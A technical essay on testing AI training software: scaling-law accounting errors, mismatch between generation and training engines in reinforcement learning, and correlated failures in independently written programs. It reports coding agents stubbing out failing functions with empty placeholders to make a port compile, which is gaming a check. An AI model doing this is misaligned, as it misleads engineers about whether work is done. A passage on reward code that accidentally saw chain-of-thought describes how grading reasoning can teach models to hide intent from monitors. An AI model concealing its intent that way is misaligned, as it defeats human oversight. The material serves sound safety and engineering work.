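| Drop the decay, but tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.497 | 0.518 |

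The last layer turns the model's internal values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the count understated the compute for the larger models by about 10% and for the smallest by about 90%, which made the best model size appear to grow faster with the compute budget than it does.

Warm-up is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises from a low value to its maximum. The 2020 study used the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models needed extra text to finish it, so at low budgets the best choice appeared to be an even smaller model with more text. The study also fixed the batch size at about half a million tokens, so the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps, which was probably too few.

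Pearce and Song independently reached part of the same explanation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They attribute much of the gap to the 2020 study using small models and leaving embedding weights out of its weight count. When they simulated the 2022 study under those conditions, they got exponents close to the 2020 value.

### Was it a learning-rate bug?

Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested another cause. The 2020 study scheduled every run's learning rate for about 130 billion tokens, even when it compared runs at a much earlier point in training. In July 2026 Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimizing language models at OpenAI, gave a stronger version of this explanation in a blog post, where he argued that the original law was wrong because of a "bug". According to 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a Chinese news report on the post, the learning rate fell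 towards zero near the planned end of training, which flattened the loss curves and made further data look useless.

Porian and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that account. First, at the computing budgets they studied, which are similar to those of the 2020 study, the best run never used more than 10 billion tokens. By that point the planned learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%, far too little to flatten a curve. Second, matching the learning rate decay to each run's length lowered the exponent by only about 0.03, and they later reproduced the 2022 law with no decay at all. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, a July 2026 commentary, makes the same objection.

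The learning-rate explanation is partly right, however. The fixed schedule did distort the scaling law, but mainly through its long warm-up. The maximum learning rate also had to suit each model's size, and Porian and colleagues tuned it together with the batch size and another optimizer setting. Learning-rate decay substantially lowered the loss of the larger models, so a developer who skipped it would get a worse model even with the right balance of size and data.

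Their table doesn't measure each cause separately, because the effect of a change may depend on the changes made before it. Their models were also much smaller than the largest in the 2022 study. Despite these limits, their results still contradict the idea that the law depended on decay, because the final set-up used none.

Most of these causes also probably don't count as bugs. Kaplan and colleagues deliberately left the embedding out of their count because the trends then looked more consistent across models of different depths. The warm-up and the batch size were settings, and the code presumably applied them as intended. Leaving out the last layer's compute looks more like a mistake, though in the accounting and not in the training software.

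Someone comparing only the losses could have missed the whole problem. The long warm-up and large batches made the small models' losses too high, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count made their compute look too low. In the runs by Porian and colleagues, these two errors almost cancelled out, so the curve of the best loss at each compute budget was nearly the same before and after the corrections, even though the recommended model sizes were very different.

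The 2022 study did contain a silent bug. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated their law by three methods, and one gave a different answer from the other two. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found the reason. According to 新智元, the fitting code averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the fit stop too early. Hoffmann's team acknowledged the mistake, and *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* reports that the corrected method agreed with the other two.

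## Why do generation and training software disagree in reinforcement learning?

Tran and Dang had to write a second training stack for their comparison, but developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually have two implementations already, because one engine generates text and another trains the model on it. Both engines calculate the probability of every token in that text, so each training step is also an unplanned differential test of the two engines.

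### Two engines, one model

At each step, a generation engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates several answers to each question. A program scores the answers, for example by checking the final number in a maths problem. A training engine, such as Megatron-LM or PyTorch's FSDP, then recalculates the probability of each token and computes the gradient, and the optimizer updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The new weights go back to the generation engine for the next step.

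Developers use two engines for speed. The generator produces one token at a time, while the trainer has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. The two therefore use different kernels and batch sizes, which makes them round differently. They may also store the weights differently. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a trainer that keeps its weights in float32 and sends bfloat16 copies to the generator. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 1 needs about 3,900 steps in one direction before its copy changes.

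Most of the resulting gaps are tiny, but some are not. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a model with 8 billion weights. After "The problem states", the generator's most probable next word was "that", but the trainer, using the same weights, gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break.

### The ratio between the engines

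Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trainer gives to an answer *y* to question *x*, let μ(y|x) be the probability that the generator gives it, and let R be the answer's reward. The simplest form of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, changes the weights in the direction

average of R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x), over answers drawn from π

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. But the answers actually come from μ, so the average is biased. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each answer a weight:

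average of w × R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x), over answers drawn from μ, with w = π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

Suppose only two answers are possible. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, but the generator gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the trainer's probability by the generator's gives weights of 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Multiplying each weight by the generator's probability gives 0.5, so each answer again counts for half.

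The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If *d*_t is the difference between the two engines' log-probabilities for token *t*, then

w = exp(d_1 + d_2 + … + d_T)

The ratio therefore depends heavily on the signs of these differences. In an answer of 10,000 tokens with a difference of 0.001 on each, the differences add up to 10 if they are all positive, which gives a ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the signs are random, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, so the ratio is typically within about 10% of 1.

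However, a ratio of 22,000 should be extremely rare. Over many answers drawn from μ, the average of π/μ is at most 1, so no more than one answer in 22,000 can have a ratio that large. If ordinary answers often had such large ratios, rounding could not explain them. More likely, the generator would be reporting different probabilities from those it used to choose the tokens.

### How the mismatch harms training

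Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem in August 2025. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-32B on 32 GPUs, using vLLM to generate text and FSDP to train. The two programs assigned clearly different probabilities to some tokens, and in extreme cases one assigned a token a probability of 1 and the other 0. Several open-source frameworks soon adopted the researchers' proposed correction.

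The following month, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance described four failed attempts to train a model with 14 billion weights to use tools. Training went well at first, then the gradients suddenly became very large and the model collapsed. The usual remedies did not help, and the researchers traced the failures to the mismatch between the generation and training engines. They have since revised the post to limit its claims to the runs that support them.

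Reinforcement learning can collapse for many reasons, so failed runs alone can't show that the mismatch was the cause. Other experiments changed the mismatch deliberately. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on maths problems with ordinary engines and then with engines that matched bit for bit. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,460 maths questions that the model could answer sometimes but not always, so that a sound method should eventually get nearly all of them right. The test was run in two frameworks, VeRL and Oat. The 2026 zero-mismatch study built VeXact, a generator that returns exactly the same probabilities as its trainer.

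| Experiment | Ordinary engines | Mismatch reduced or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 8 billion weights | Reward collapses; loss spikes around step 318 | Trains smoothly |
| Qi and colleagues, 1.5 billion weights | Accuracy peaks at 73% (VeRL) or 84% (Oat), then falls | Reaches 99% |
| VeXact, mixture of experts, 30 billion weights | Validation reward falls from 0.293 to 0.067 | Validation reward reaches 0.534 |
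| VeXact, 1.7 billion weights | Training reward falls from about 0.87 to nearly 0 | Training reward stays around 0.93 |

The VeXact results are the best evidence that the mismatch itself can cause a collapse. The third row uses a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch, so other stabilising techniques can't explain the result. VeXact also remained more stable in repeats of the last row's experiment with other random seeds, another dataset and another model family. But these experiments cannot distinguish rounding from a bug in the ordinary generator, because VeXact replaces the generator's kernels and would remove either one.

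Part of the harm comes from how common algorithms limit their updates. PPO and GRPO divide a token's current probability by its probability when the generator wrote it. If the ratio has already moved too far from 1 in the direction the reward favours, they ignore the token, because the model should already have learned enough from it. A numerical gap can push the ratio past that limit before the model has learned anything. Hugging Face calls this "phantom clipping" and encountered it in a trivial test that trained a small model to give the shortest possible answer. The model failed to learn when the trainer calculated in float32 and the generator in bfloat16, but succeeded when both used float32.

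Hugging Face concluded that training fails exactly when the two engines use different precisions and the learning rate is too low to compensate. But in its own results, a run with bfloat16 in both engines also failed at the low learning rate. The trainer in that run stored its weights in bfloat16 too, so rounding probably erased most of the tiny updates.

### Reweighting the samples

Importance weights are the most direct correction, but they can be very noisy. In the Thinking Machines Lab run that used them, the KL divergence between the engines stayed around 0.001. This divergence is the average amount by which the generator's log-probability exceeds the trainer's on the tokens the generator chooses. If the figure is per token, the log of the weight for a 4,096-token answer, the longest allowed, would average about −4.1, which corresponds to a weight of about 1/60. Since the weights average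 about 1, a few answers must have very large weights and dominate the update. Thinking Machines Lab still found that a correction was enough to keep its run stable.

Most methods therefore limit the weights. Truncation replaces *w* with the smaller of *w* and a cap *C*, while masking discards tokens or answers whose weight exceeds the cap. Both methods can use a weight for each token or one for the whole answer. Weighting single tokens is less noisy, but it ignores the chance that the trainer's version of the model would have written different text up to that point. In the test by Qi and colleagues, truncating the weights of single tokens only delayed the collapse, and accuracy peaked at 82% in VeRL and 88% in Oat. Masking whole answers prevented the collapse, but learning was slow and accuracy stopped at 95%.

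A fixed cap also treats tokens unevenly. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the ratio for a token with trainer probability *p* is

w = p + (1 − p) × e^ε

where ε is the difference between the engines' log-odds for that token. If ε is 1, the ratio is about 2.5 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 1.02 for one with a probability of 0.99. A fixed cap would therefore mostly affect unlikely tokens, even when the engines disagree just as much about likely ones. The researchers use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p) instead, where λ is a setting, so the cap is tighter for likely tokens. On three mixture-of-experts models, this gave the best average over five maths benchmarks. Such models need a cap most, because the engines sometimes send a token to different experts, which makes very large ratios more common.

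The best correction also depends on the cause of the gap. Many systems save time by letting the generator continue with old weights while the trainer moves on. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two causes by running the trainer once more with the generator's old weights:

log π_new − log μ = (log π_new − log π_old) + (log π_old − log μ)

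The first bracket is the policy lag, the effect of the old weights, and the second is the numerical discrepancy between the engines. The researchers trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. One method, score centering, subtracts the average gradient expected under the generator's probabilities. With an 8-bit generator and current weights, it reached 46.5% accuracy, the same as training with an ordinary 16-bit generator. With a generator that kept its original weights throughout, it reached only 12.2%, or 32.0% when combined with importance weights.

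Researchers disagree about whether the numerical part of the mismatch stays constant. Li and colleagues found that it stayed roughly the same size, but they studied short runs, which they chose because the runs had not collapsed. Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow before every collapse and suggest using it as an early warning. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that its size depends on the model's current weights and that smaller updates keep it small. The mismatch could well be steady early in a run and grow later.

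Many implementations need an extra forward pass to calculate the weights. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the extra forward pass accounts for a quarter of the total.

Importance weights also leave a mismatch at deployment, because the correction optimises the model as the trainer calculates it, but developers usually serve the finished model with the generation engine. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should optimise the generator's version instead. A small test suggests that the difference between the two versions matters. During the first ten steps, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the wrong direction for their reward with ordinary engines, compared with none with VeXact.

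### Using a more precise number format

Another remedy is to replace bfloat16 with float16 in both engines. Both formats take 16 bits, but float16's rounding errors are about an eighth as large. Qi and colleagues found that the switch reduced the mismatch over whole answers by a factor of about 24. Accuracy on their training questions reached 99%. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was 39%, compared with 34% for the best correction in bfloat16. The choice of correction made little difference with float16.

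The switch did not slow training, but float16 has a much narrower range than bfloat16. Its largest value is about 65,500, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸. Very small gradients can also become zero in float16, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divides the gradients by it afterwards. The largest models tested had 14 billion weights, or 30 billion with a mixture of experts, and the researchers acknowledge that overflow could be a problem in much larger ones.

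Raising the generator's precision alone can also work. A bfloat16 trainer was stable with a float32 generator, but generation took nearly three times as long. For low-precision generators, *QaRL* (2026) describes the opposite approach of adapting the trainer to the generator's arithmetic.

### Making the engines identical

If the engines return the same bits, every ratio is 1 and no correction is needed. In the Thinking Machines run with matching engines, the KL divergence was exactly zero at every step. Matching the engines required batch-invariant kernels, which had slowed generation considerably in the lab's earlier speed test.

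vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source version that joins vLLM to TorchTitan, PyTorch's training code. Engineers checked every kernel in the forward pass of a model with 1.7 billion weights. They copied vLLM's fused operations into the trainer and wrote backward passes for them. Over 100 steps, the model learned faster and reached a higher reward than with mismatched kernels, but the run took 2.4 times as long.

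Later work has made exact matching faster and more widely usable. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (May 2026) reports cutting the generator's time from 262 seconds to 5.4 and the trainer's from 157 to 17.1, in a project that also provides exact matching. Much of the gain came from removing Python overhead and processing answers in batches, so these figures don't show how much time exact matching still adds. Generators and trainers often divide a model differently, so *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents kernels that add numbers in the same tree-shaped order however many chips share a matrix. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) extends exact matching to vLLM and Megatron, with a written contract that fixes every choice affecting rounding.

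Some developers accept a small remaining gap. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model whose training and generation share one engine and one copy of the weights. The two tasks still use different kernels, so the developers calculate the final scores in float32 and make the trainer reuse the experts that the generator chose.

Batch-invariant kernels can give a recorded answer the same probabilities in the generation and training engines, even when the run that produced it cannot be repeated bit for bit. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* warns that a run cannot be repeated this way when the model uses external tools over several turns, because the tools take varying amounts of time and requests reach the generator in a different order.

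### Using the gap to find bugs

The comparison is cheap, because the trainer has to calculate the probabilities anyway and the generator can return its own. It also runs continuously on text from the current model, whereas most of the tests in earlier sections ran once, on a small model or an artificial input. NVIDIA's *Add New Models* makes agreement between the engines a condition for adding a model to the company's reinforcement-learning software. To measure the gap, NVIDIA uses

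score = average of exp(|d_t|) over all tokens

A perfect match scores 1, and NVIDIA typically considers scores below 1.03 to 1.05 acceptable. A gap of 0.001 on every token gives a score of 1.001. But a fault that causes a gap of 1 on one token in a thousand raises the score by only 0.0017, so it would pass easily. Testers therefore need to look at the largest gaps as well as the average.

Bugs have caused such gaps. According to Unsloth's *FP16 vs BF16 for RL*, versions of vLLM before 0.11.0 had a faulty attention mechanism on A100 and similar GPUs. But Unsloth reports that the ordinary gap is smaller on newer GPUs, so a larger gap on one kind of GPU doesn't necessarily indicate a bug.

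A small gap between the generator's and trainer's probabilities can also be misleading. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the generator uses top-p sampling with a cutoff that drops the least likely one. It then samples the other two with probabilities of 0.667 and 0.333. If it reports the original 0.6 and 0.3, it matches the trainer even though it drew the text from a different distribution. Yao and colleagues had to modify vLLM because it did not directly return the adjusted probabilities used for sampling. Li and colleagues describe another fault of this kind, in which software converts the generated tokens to text and back and gets different tokens. Passing the original token IDs to the trainer prevents this.

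Developers can also monitor the wrong pair of probabilities. In one VeXact experiment, the usual measures of divergence stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Those measures compared the trainer's current probabilities with its own earlier ones, not with the generator's, so they could not detect a gap between the two.

Even a perfect comparison of the two engines' token probabilities tests only the forward pass. Qi and colleagues found and corrected a bug in VeRL's version of the GRPO loss, which the software calculates after the probabilities. The engines could agree on every token's probability and training would still have that bug. The comparison would also miss a wrong gradient, a faulty optimizer or a flipped reward like the one at OpenAI.

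Some remedies also make bugs harder to notice. Importance weights treat every disagreement as a legitimate difference between two distributions. If the generator has a faulty attention kernel, the weights may keep training stable while users still get the faulty model. Making the trainer reuse the generator's choice of experts would copy any routing bug in the generator into training. If the engines share their forward kernels, as in the vLLM and TorchTitan project, an error in one of those kernels causes no disagreement between them.

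Developers can keep the comparison useful by recording the raw gap before they apply any correction. They can also score a fixed set of answers with both engines after each software update, with expert reuse turned off. A sudden increase in the gap would then point to the latest update. If the engines are expected to match bitwise, even a one-bit difference signals a change. The engineers on the vLLM and TorchTitan project called their set-up fragile because it kept separate copies of the model code for training and generation, and any slight change to either copy would break the match. This fragility helps testers catch accidental changes that a test with a tolerance would miss.

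## Which mistakes do independent implementations share?

Two programs can share a mistake even when they share no code, because their programmers misread the same specification or got the same difficult case wrong. Software engineers argued about this problem in the 1980s when discussing N-version programming, a method Chen and Avizienis had proposed for making software more reliable. Several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them produce. A related scheme with two programs controlled wing flaps on the Airbus A310 and railway signals in Sweden. The railway signals turned red when the two programs disagreed.

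Supporters also recommended using two versions for testing. Engineers could run both on a huge number of inputs and accept the output whenever the two matched, without working out any answers by hand. This method, called differential testing, assumes that the two versions rarely make the same mistake.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random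 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their 241 true-or-false outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

In an earlier experiment with the same task, rounding sometimes made correct programs disagree because they calculated in different orders. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every student the same function for comparing numbers to a limited precision.

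Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. If the failures had been independent, about 127 joint failures would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher.

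Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking only for an angle of 0 degrees, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either fault.

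### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the inputs, or 0.01%. If the programmers share a misunderstanding and make no other mistakes, both programs fail on the same 1%, a hundred times as many inputs.

Authors who never communicate can still produce joint failures, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the theory in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen author's program fails on input *x*. Then two programs by different authors both fail with probability

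average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The first term is the prediction under independence, and the second is positive whenever difficulty varies between inputs. If half of all programs fail on the hardest 2% of inputs and none fail on the rest, then on average a program fails on 1% of inputs, but two programs fail together on 0.5%.

A tester who compares two programs also needs to know how often only one of them fails, because those inputs always produce a disagreement.

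| Two programs that each fail on 1% of inputs | Both fail | Only one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.01% | 1.98% |
| Half of authors fail on the hardest 2% of inputs | 0.5% | 1% |
| The same misunderstanding and no other faults | 1% | 0% |

In the middle row, joint failures are 50 times as common as independence predicts, which is bad for a voting system. But the tester still sees a disagreement on one input in a hundred, more than enough to start an investigation. Correlated failures therefore harm voting much more than they harm testing, unless the programs fail on exactly the same inputs.

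The 1986 data fit this pattern. Knight and Leveson's tables imply that 16,461 inputs made at least one program fail, and that 92% of those made only one fail. Six programs never failed, so comparing all 27 would have produced a disagreement on every one of these inputs. Even programs with the same fault often failed on different inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs that contained it, but it made two or more fail together on only eight inputs. The straight-line mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, so on 194 inputs it affected only the first.

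When only two programs are compared, the faults found depend heavily on which two are chosen. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those and 613 others. If their wrong outputs matched on the 323 shared inputs, a comparison would have shown 613 disagreements, all caused by the California program, and missed every failure of the Virginia program.

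### Replies from the method's supporters

Avizienis and three former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, disputed the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics mainly objected that the students had worked too casually. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In an experiment at UCLA, paid two-person teams wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Testing after acceptance uncovered five more faults, including one identical pair.

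Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had never tested independence, because it had counted matching faults rather than inputs on which several programs failed. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same difficult input. The strongest answer to the charge of casual work is a later NASA experiment that ran this test on 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's. It also rejected independence, and Kelly was in the group that reported it.

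Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even when the programs gave different wrong answers, whereas a voting system outputs a wrong answer only if a majority agrees on it. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has also failed, because it gives no answer. That reply is fair for an aircraft, but Joseph's distinction matters in differential testing, where two different wrong answers still produce a disagreement and only matching ones go undetected.

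The supporters were right that voting can still be useful when programs' failures are not fully independent. In the 1986 experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a majority vote of three. That was a large improvement, but fully independent failures would have brought the rate down to about 0.000001. Knight and Leveson argued only that engineers should not calculate the method's reliability as if failures were independent.

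The argument also exposed a drawback of comparing programs internally. The UCLA programs had to output intermediate results for the system to compare, and Avizienis and colleagues acknowledged that this limited the teams' design choices. Layer-by-layer comparison of training software has the same drawback, because both stacks must calculate the same intermediate quantities, which gives programmers less freedom to find a different approach.

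### What two training stacks share

Two training stacks from different companies can still have a lot in common. Even numbat and PyTorch read the same settings file, released weights and medical questions, and most second implementations would share more than that with the first.

| Shared part | Why both stacks could be wrong together | A more independent comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor kernels | Both frameworks may call NVIDIA's matrix library | The same operation on a CPU or another company's chip |
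| Compiler | A fault like the one in XLA's approximate top-k affects any program that uses the operation | A build with another compiler |
| Tokenizer | Both stacks train on the same wrongly divided text | A separately written tokenizer |
| Copied reference code | A framework and its reference may contain the same published model code | Code by someone who has read the paper but not the code |
| Published formula | Both authors implement the same error faithfully | A new derivation of the formula |
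| Specification | Both programs do what it says, which is not what its authors wanted | A separate statement of what the result is for |

In the first four rows, the tester can replace the shared part, though this makes testing slower or takes more work. Replacing code does not help with the last two rows. For example, a developer who shared the misconception behind the gradient-accumulation bug would have written the same bug.

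### Reasoning text in the reward

An error at Anthropic shows that a specification or configuration can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the reward depends on the reasoning, training can teach the model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which makes the text less useful as a warning.

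Anthropic therefore generally avoids rewarding or penalising the reasoning. But Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to this reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the code passed the reasoning to a preference model, a trained model that scores answers. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

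Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test of whether models can carry out a hidden task unnoticed, the success rate on long reasoning texts rose from about 0% in earlier models to 3.8%. The error does not explain that rise well, because it had also affected Opus 4.6, the model's immediate predecessor.

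*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an earlier error of this kind, which exposed reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for the reasoning text.) In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly having avoided the problem.

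OpenAI then built a system to detect such exposure automatically, scanned its earlier training runs and found that it had made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, several recent models were trained partly with language-model graders that saw the reasoning as well as the answers. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

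OpenAI looked for harm by comparing a grader that saw the reasoning with one that did not. They agreed about as often as two graders that did not see the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. A measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. Redwood Research found this mostly reassuring, but noted that if the two differently instructed graders disagree 3% of the time, the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect of the reasoning, which might matter over a very large training run. Kernel comparisons have the same problem when the tolerance is set from run-to-run variation.

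### A specification that would expose the error

A second training stack would probably not have caught the exposure if it had used the same configuration. If that configuration specified sending the whole transcript to the grader, both stacks would send the same text, get the same reward and calculate the same gradient. Even a bitwise match would prove only that both had followed the configuration.

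The fault becomes testable once someone writes down the rule that the instruction breaks. Let *x* be the task, *c* the reasoning, *a* everything the model does or says outside its reasoning, and R the reward. The rule is

R(x, c, a) = R(x, c′, a) for any two reasoning texts c and c′

A second team that built its reward code from this rule rather than from the existing configuration would give the grader only *x* and *a*, so the two stacks would differ in what they send the grader. The comparison would also have to include the affected kinds of task, since a test on programming problems alone could have missed all three areas.

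A tester can also check the rule with only one stack. Redwood Research suggests taking random attempts, changing only the reasoning, and checking whether the reward changes. If the grader's scores vary by chance, that variation could hide a small effect. Comparing the text that reaches the grader before and after the change is more sensitive. That text should be bit-for-bit identical, so the tester needs no tolerance, however erratic the grader is.

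A person could also read what the grader receives. With exposure in 8% of attempts, a random sample of 100 would have a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one case. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours. The earlier error was much rarer. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 100 would have about a 1% chance of including a case, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 attempts, so an automatic check is better for errors this rare.

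Even if an implementation passes a perfect test of this rule, training can still affect how the model reasons. Models sometimes do part of their thinking in the visible answer, which the grader is supposed to read.

### Cheaper second implementations

Few organisations have written a second training stack, because it takes so much work. AI coding agents are reducing that work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would need a year to rewrite its 535,496 lines of Zig. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, and the new version passed the whole test suite on all six platforms after 11 days.

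This was a mechanical port, however, not an independent second version. The agents translated 1,448 files one by one, and other copies of Claude checked that each new file behaved like the old one. Such a port should reproduce any mistake in the original's logic. The agents also translated only Bun's Zig code, not the C and C++ libraries it embeds for cryptography, databases and running JavaScript. Comparing such a port with the original is a good way to find translation errors, but to find errors in its existing code, a laboratory has to give the agents a specification and keep the code from them.

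Bun also had a test suite that did not depend on the programming language, with about a million assertions (checks on the program's output). The agents needed these tests, since at one stage they got the code to compile by replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders, until Sumner changed their instructions. A new training stack has no comparable set of known answers. If agents instead adjust the new stack until it matches the old one, they may copy the old one's errors too.

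### Do AI-written versions fail together?

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models, working in five coding tools, and asked each for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

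| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures for a majority of three | About 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but voting improved them only threefold, compared with about seventeenfold in 1986. Most of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. The remaining failures overlapped closely. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Because the outputs are true or false, two programs that get the same condition wrong give the same wrong answer, so comparing such a pair would probably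 reveal nothing.

Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25, but a circle of radius 2 contains them. With a permitted radius of 3, the faulty programs wrongly report that the points do not fit. Programs from different companies' models, in all three languages, made this mistake.

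As in 1986, comparing all the programs would have exposed every failure, because 27 of them never failed. A majority vote among a few programs could still have picked the wrong answer. Ron and colleagues tested only one task and generated one program per combination, so a repeat of the experiment might give different exact figures.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks: 224 programming-contest problems, with 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of the same T tests, independence predicts

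expected shared failures = F₁ × F₂ / T

If one program fails three of ten tests and another fails four, chance predicts that they share 1.2 failures on average. Sharing three would be about 2.4 standard deviations above that prediction. Across all pairs, the overlap averaged 2.04 standard deviations above chance, and 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, that percentage rose to 71.8%. The formula treats all tests as equally difficult, so part of the overlap reflects hard tests rather than a common way of thinking, but either cause makes programs fail together.

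Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain possible if their failures had been independent. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language helped little, and asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The least correlated pairs combined strong models from different developers. Many of the 12 models were small or already old, so newer models should fail less often. Their remaining failures may still be correlated, since even the stronger models in the study tended to repeat their own mistakes.

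A laboratory that uses one model to write both versions of its training code should therefore expect them to share many mistakes. It would do better to have another developer's model write the second version from the specification alone, and to have someone else write the tests. Neither study tested training software, where rounding would make the comparison harder.

Implementations written by models can also help test the specification itself. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a passage that left unclear how to compare angles. Two readings were equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different answers at limited precision. The models did not all choose the same reading, so their disagreement exposed the ambiguity. A developer could similarly ask several models to implement a loss function from its written description. If some implementations average over tokens and others over micro-batches,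 the developer needs to correct the description before anyone trains a model with that loss.

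## What can be checked without a second implementation?

Writing a second training stack takes a lot of work, and the two stacks can still share mistakes. But many faults break a rule that engineers can check within a single run. For example, copies of the same weight on two chips should match, and engineers can check this without knowing the correct value. Engineers can also prove mathematically that a way of dividing the work among chips is correct, or check a chip's arithmetic during training.

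### Learning rules from correct runs

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, presented TrainCheck, a tool that infers such rules automatically. An engineer first runs it on a few programs that work, such as official tutorials. TrainCheck records their function calls and the changes to the model and optimizer, then looks for patterns of five kinds:

| Pattern | Example |
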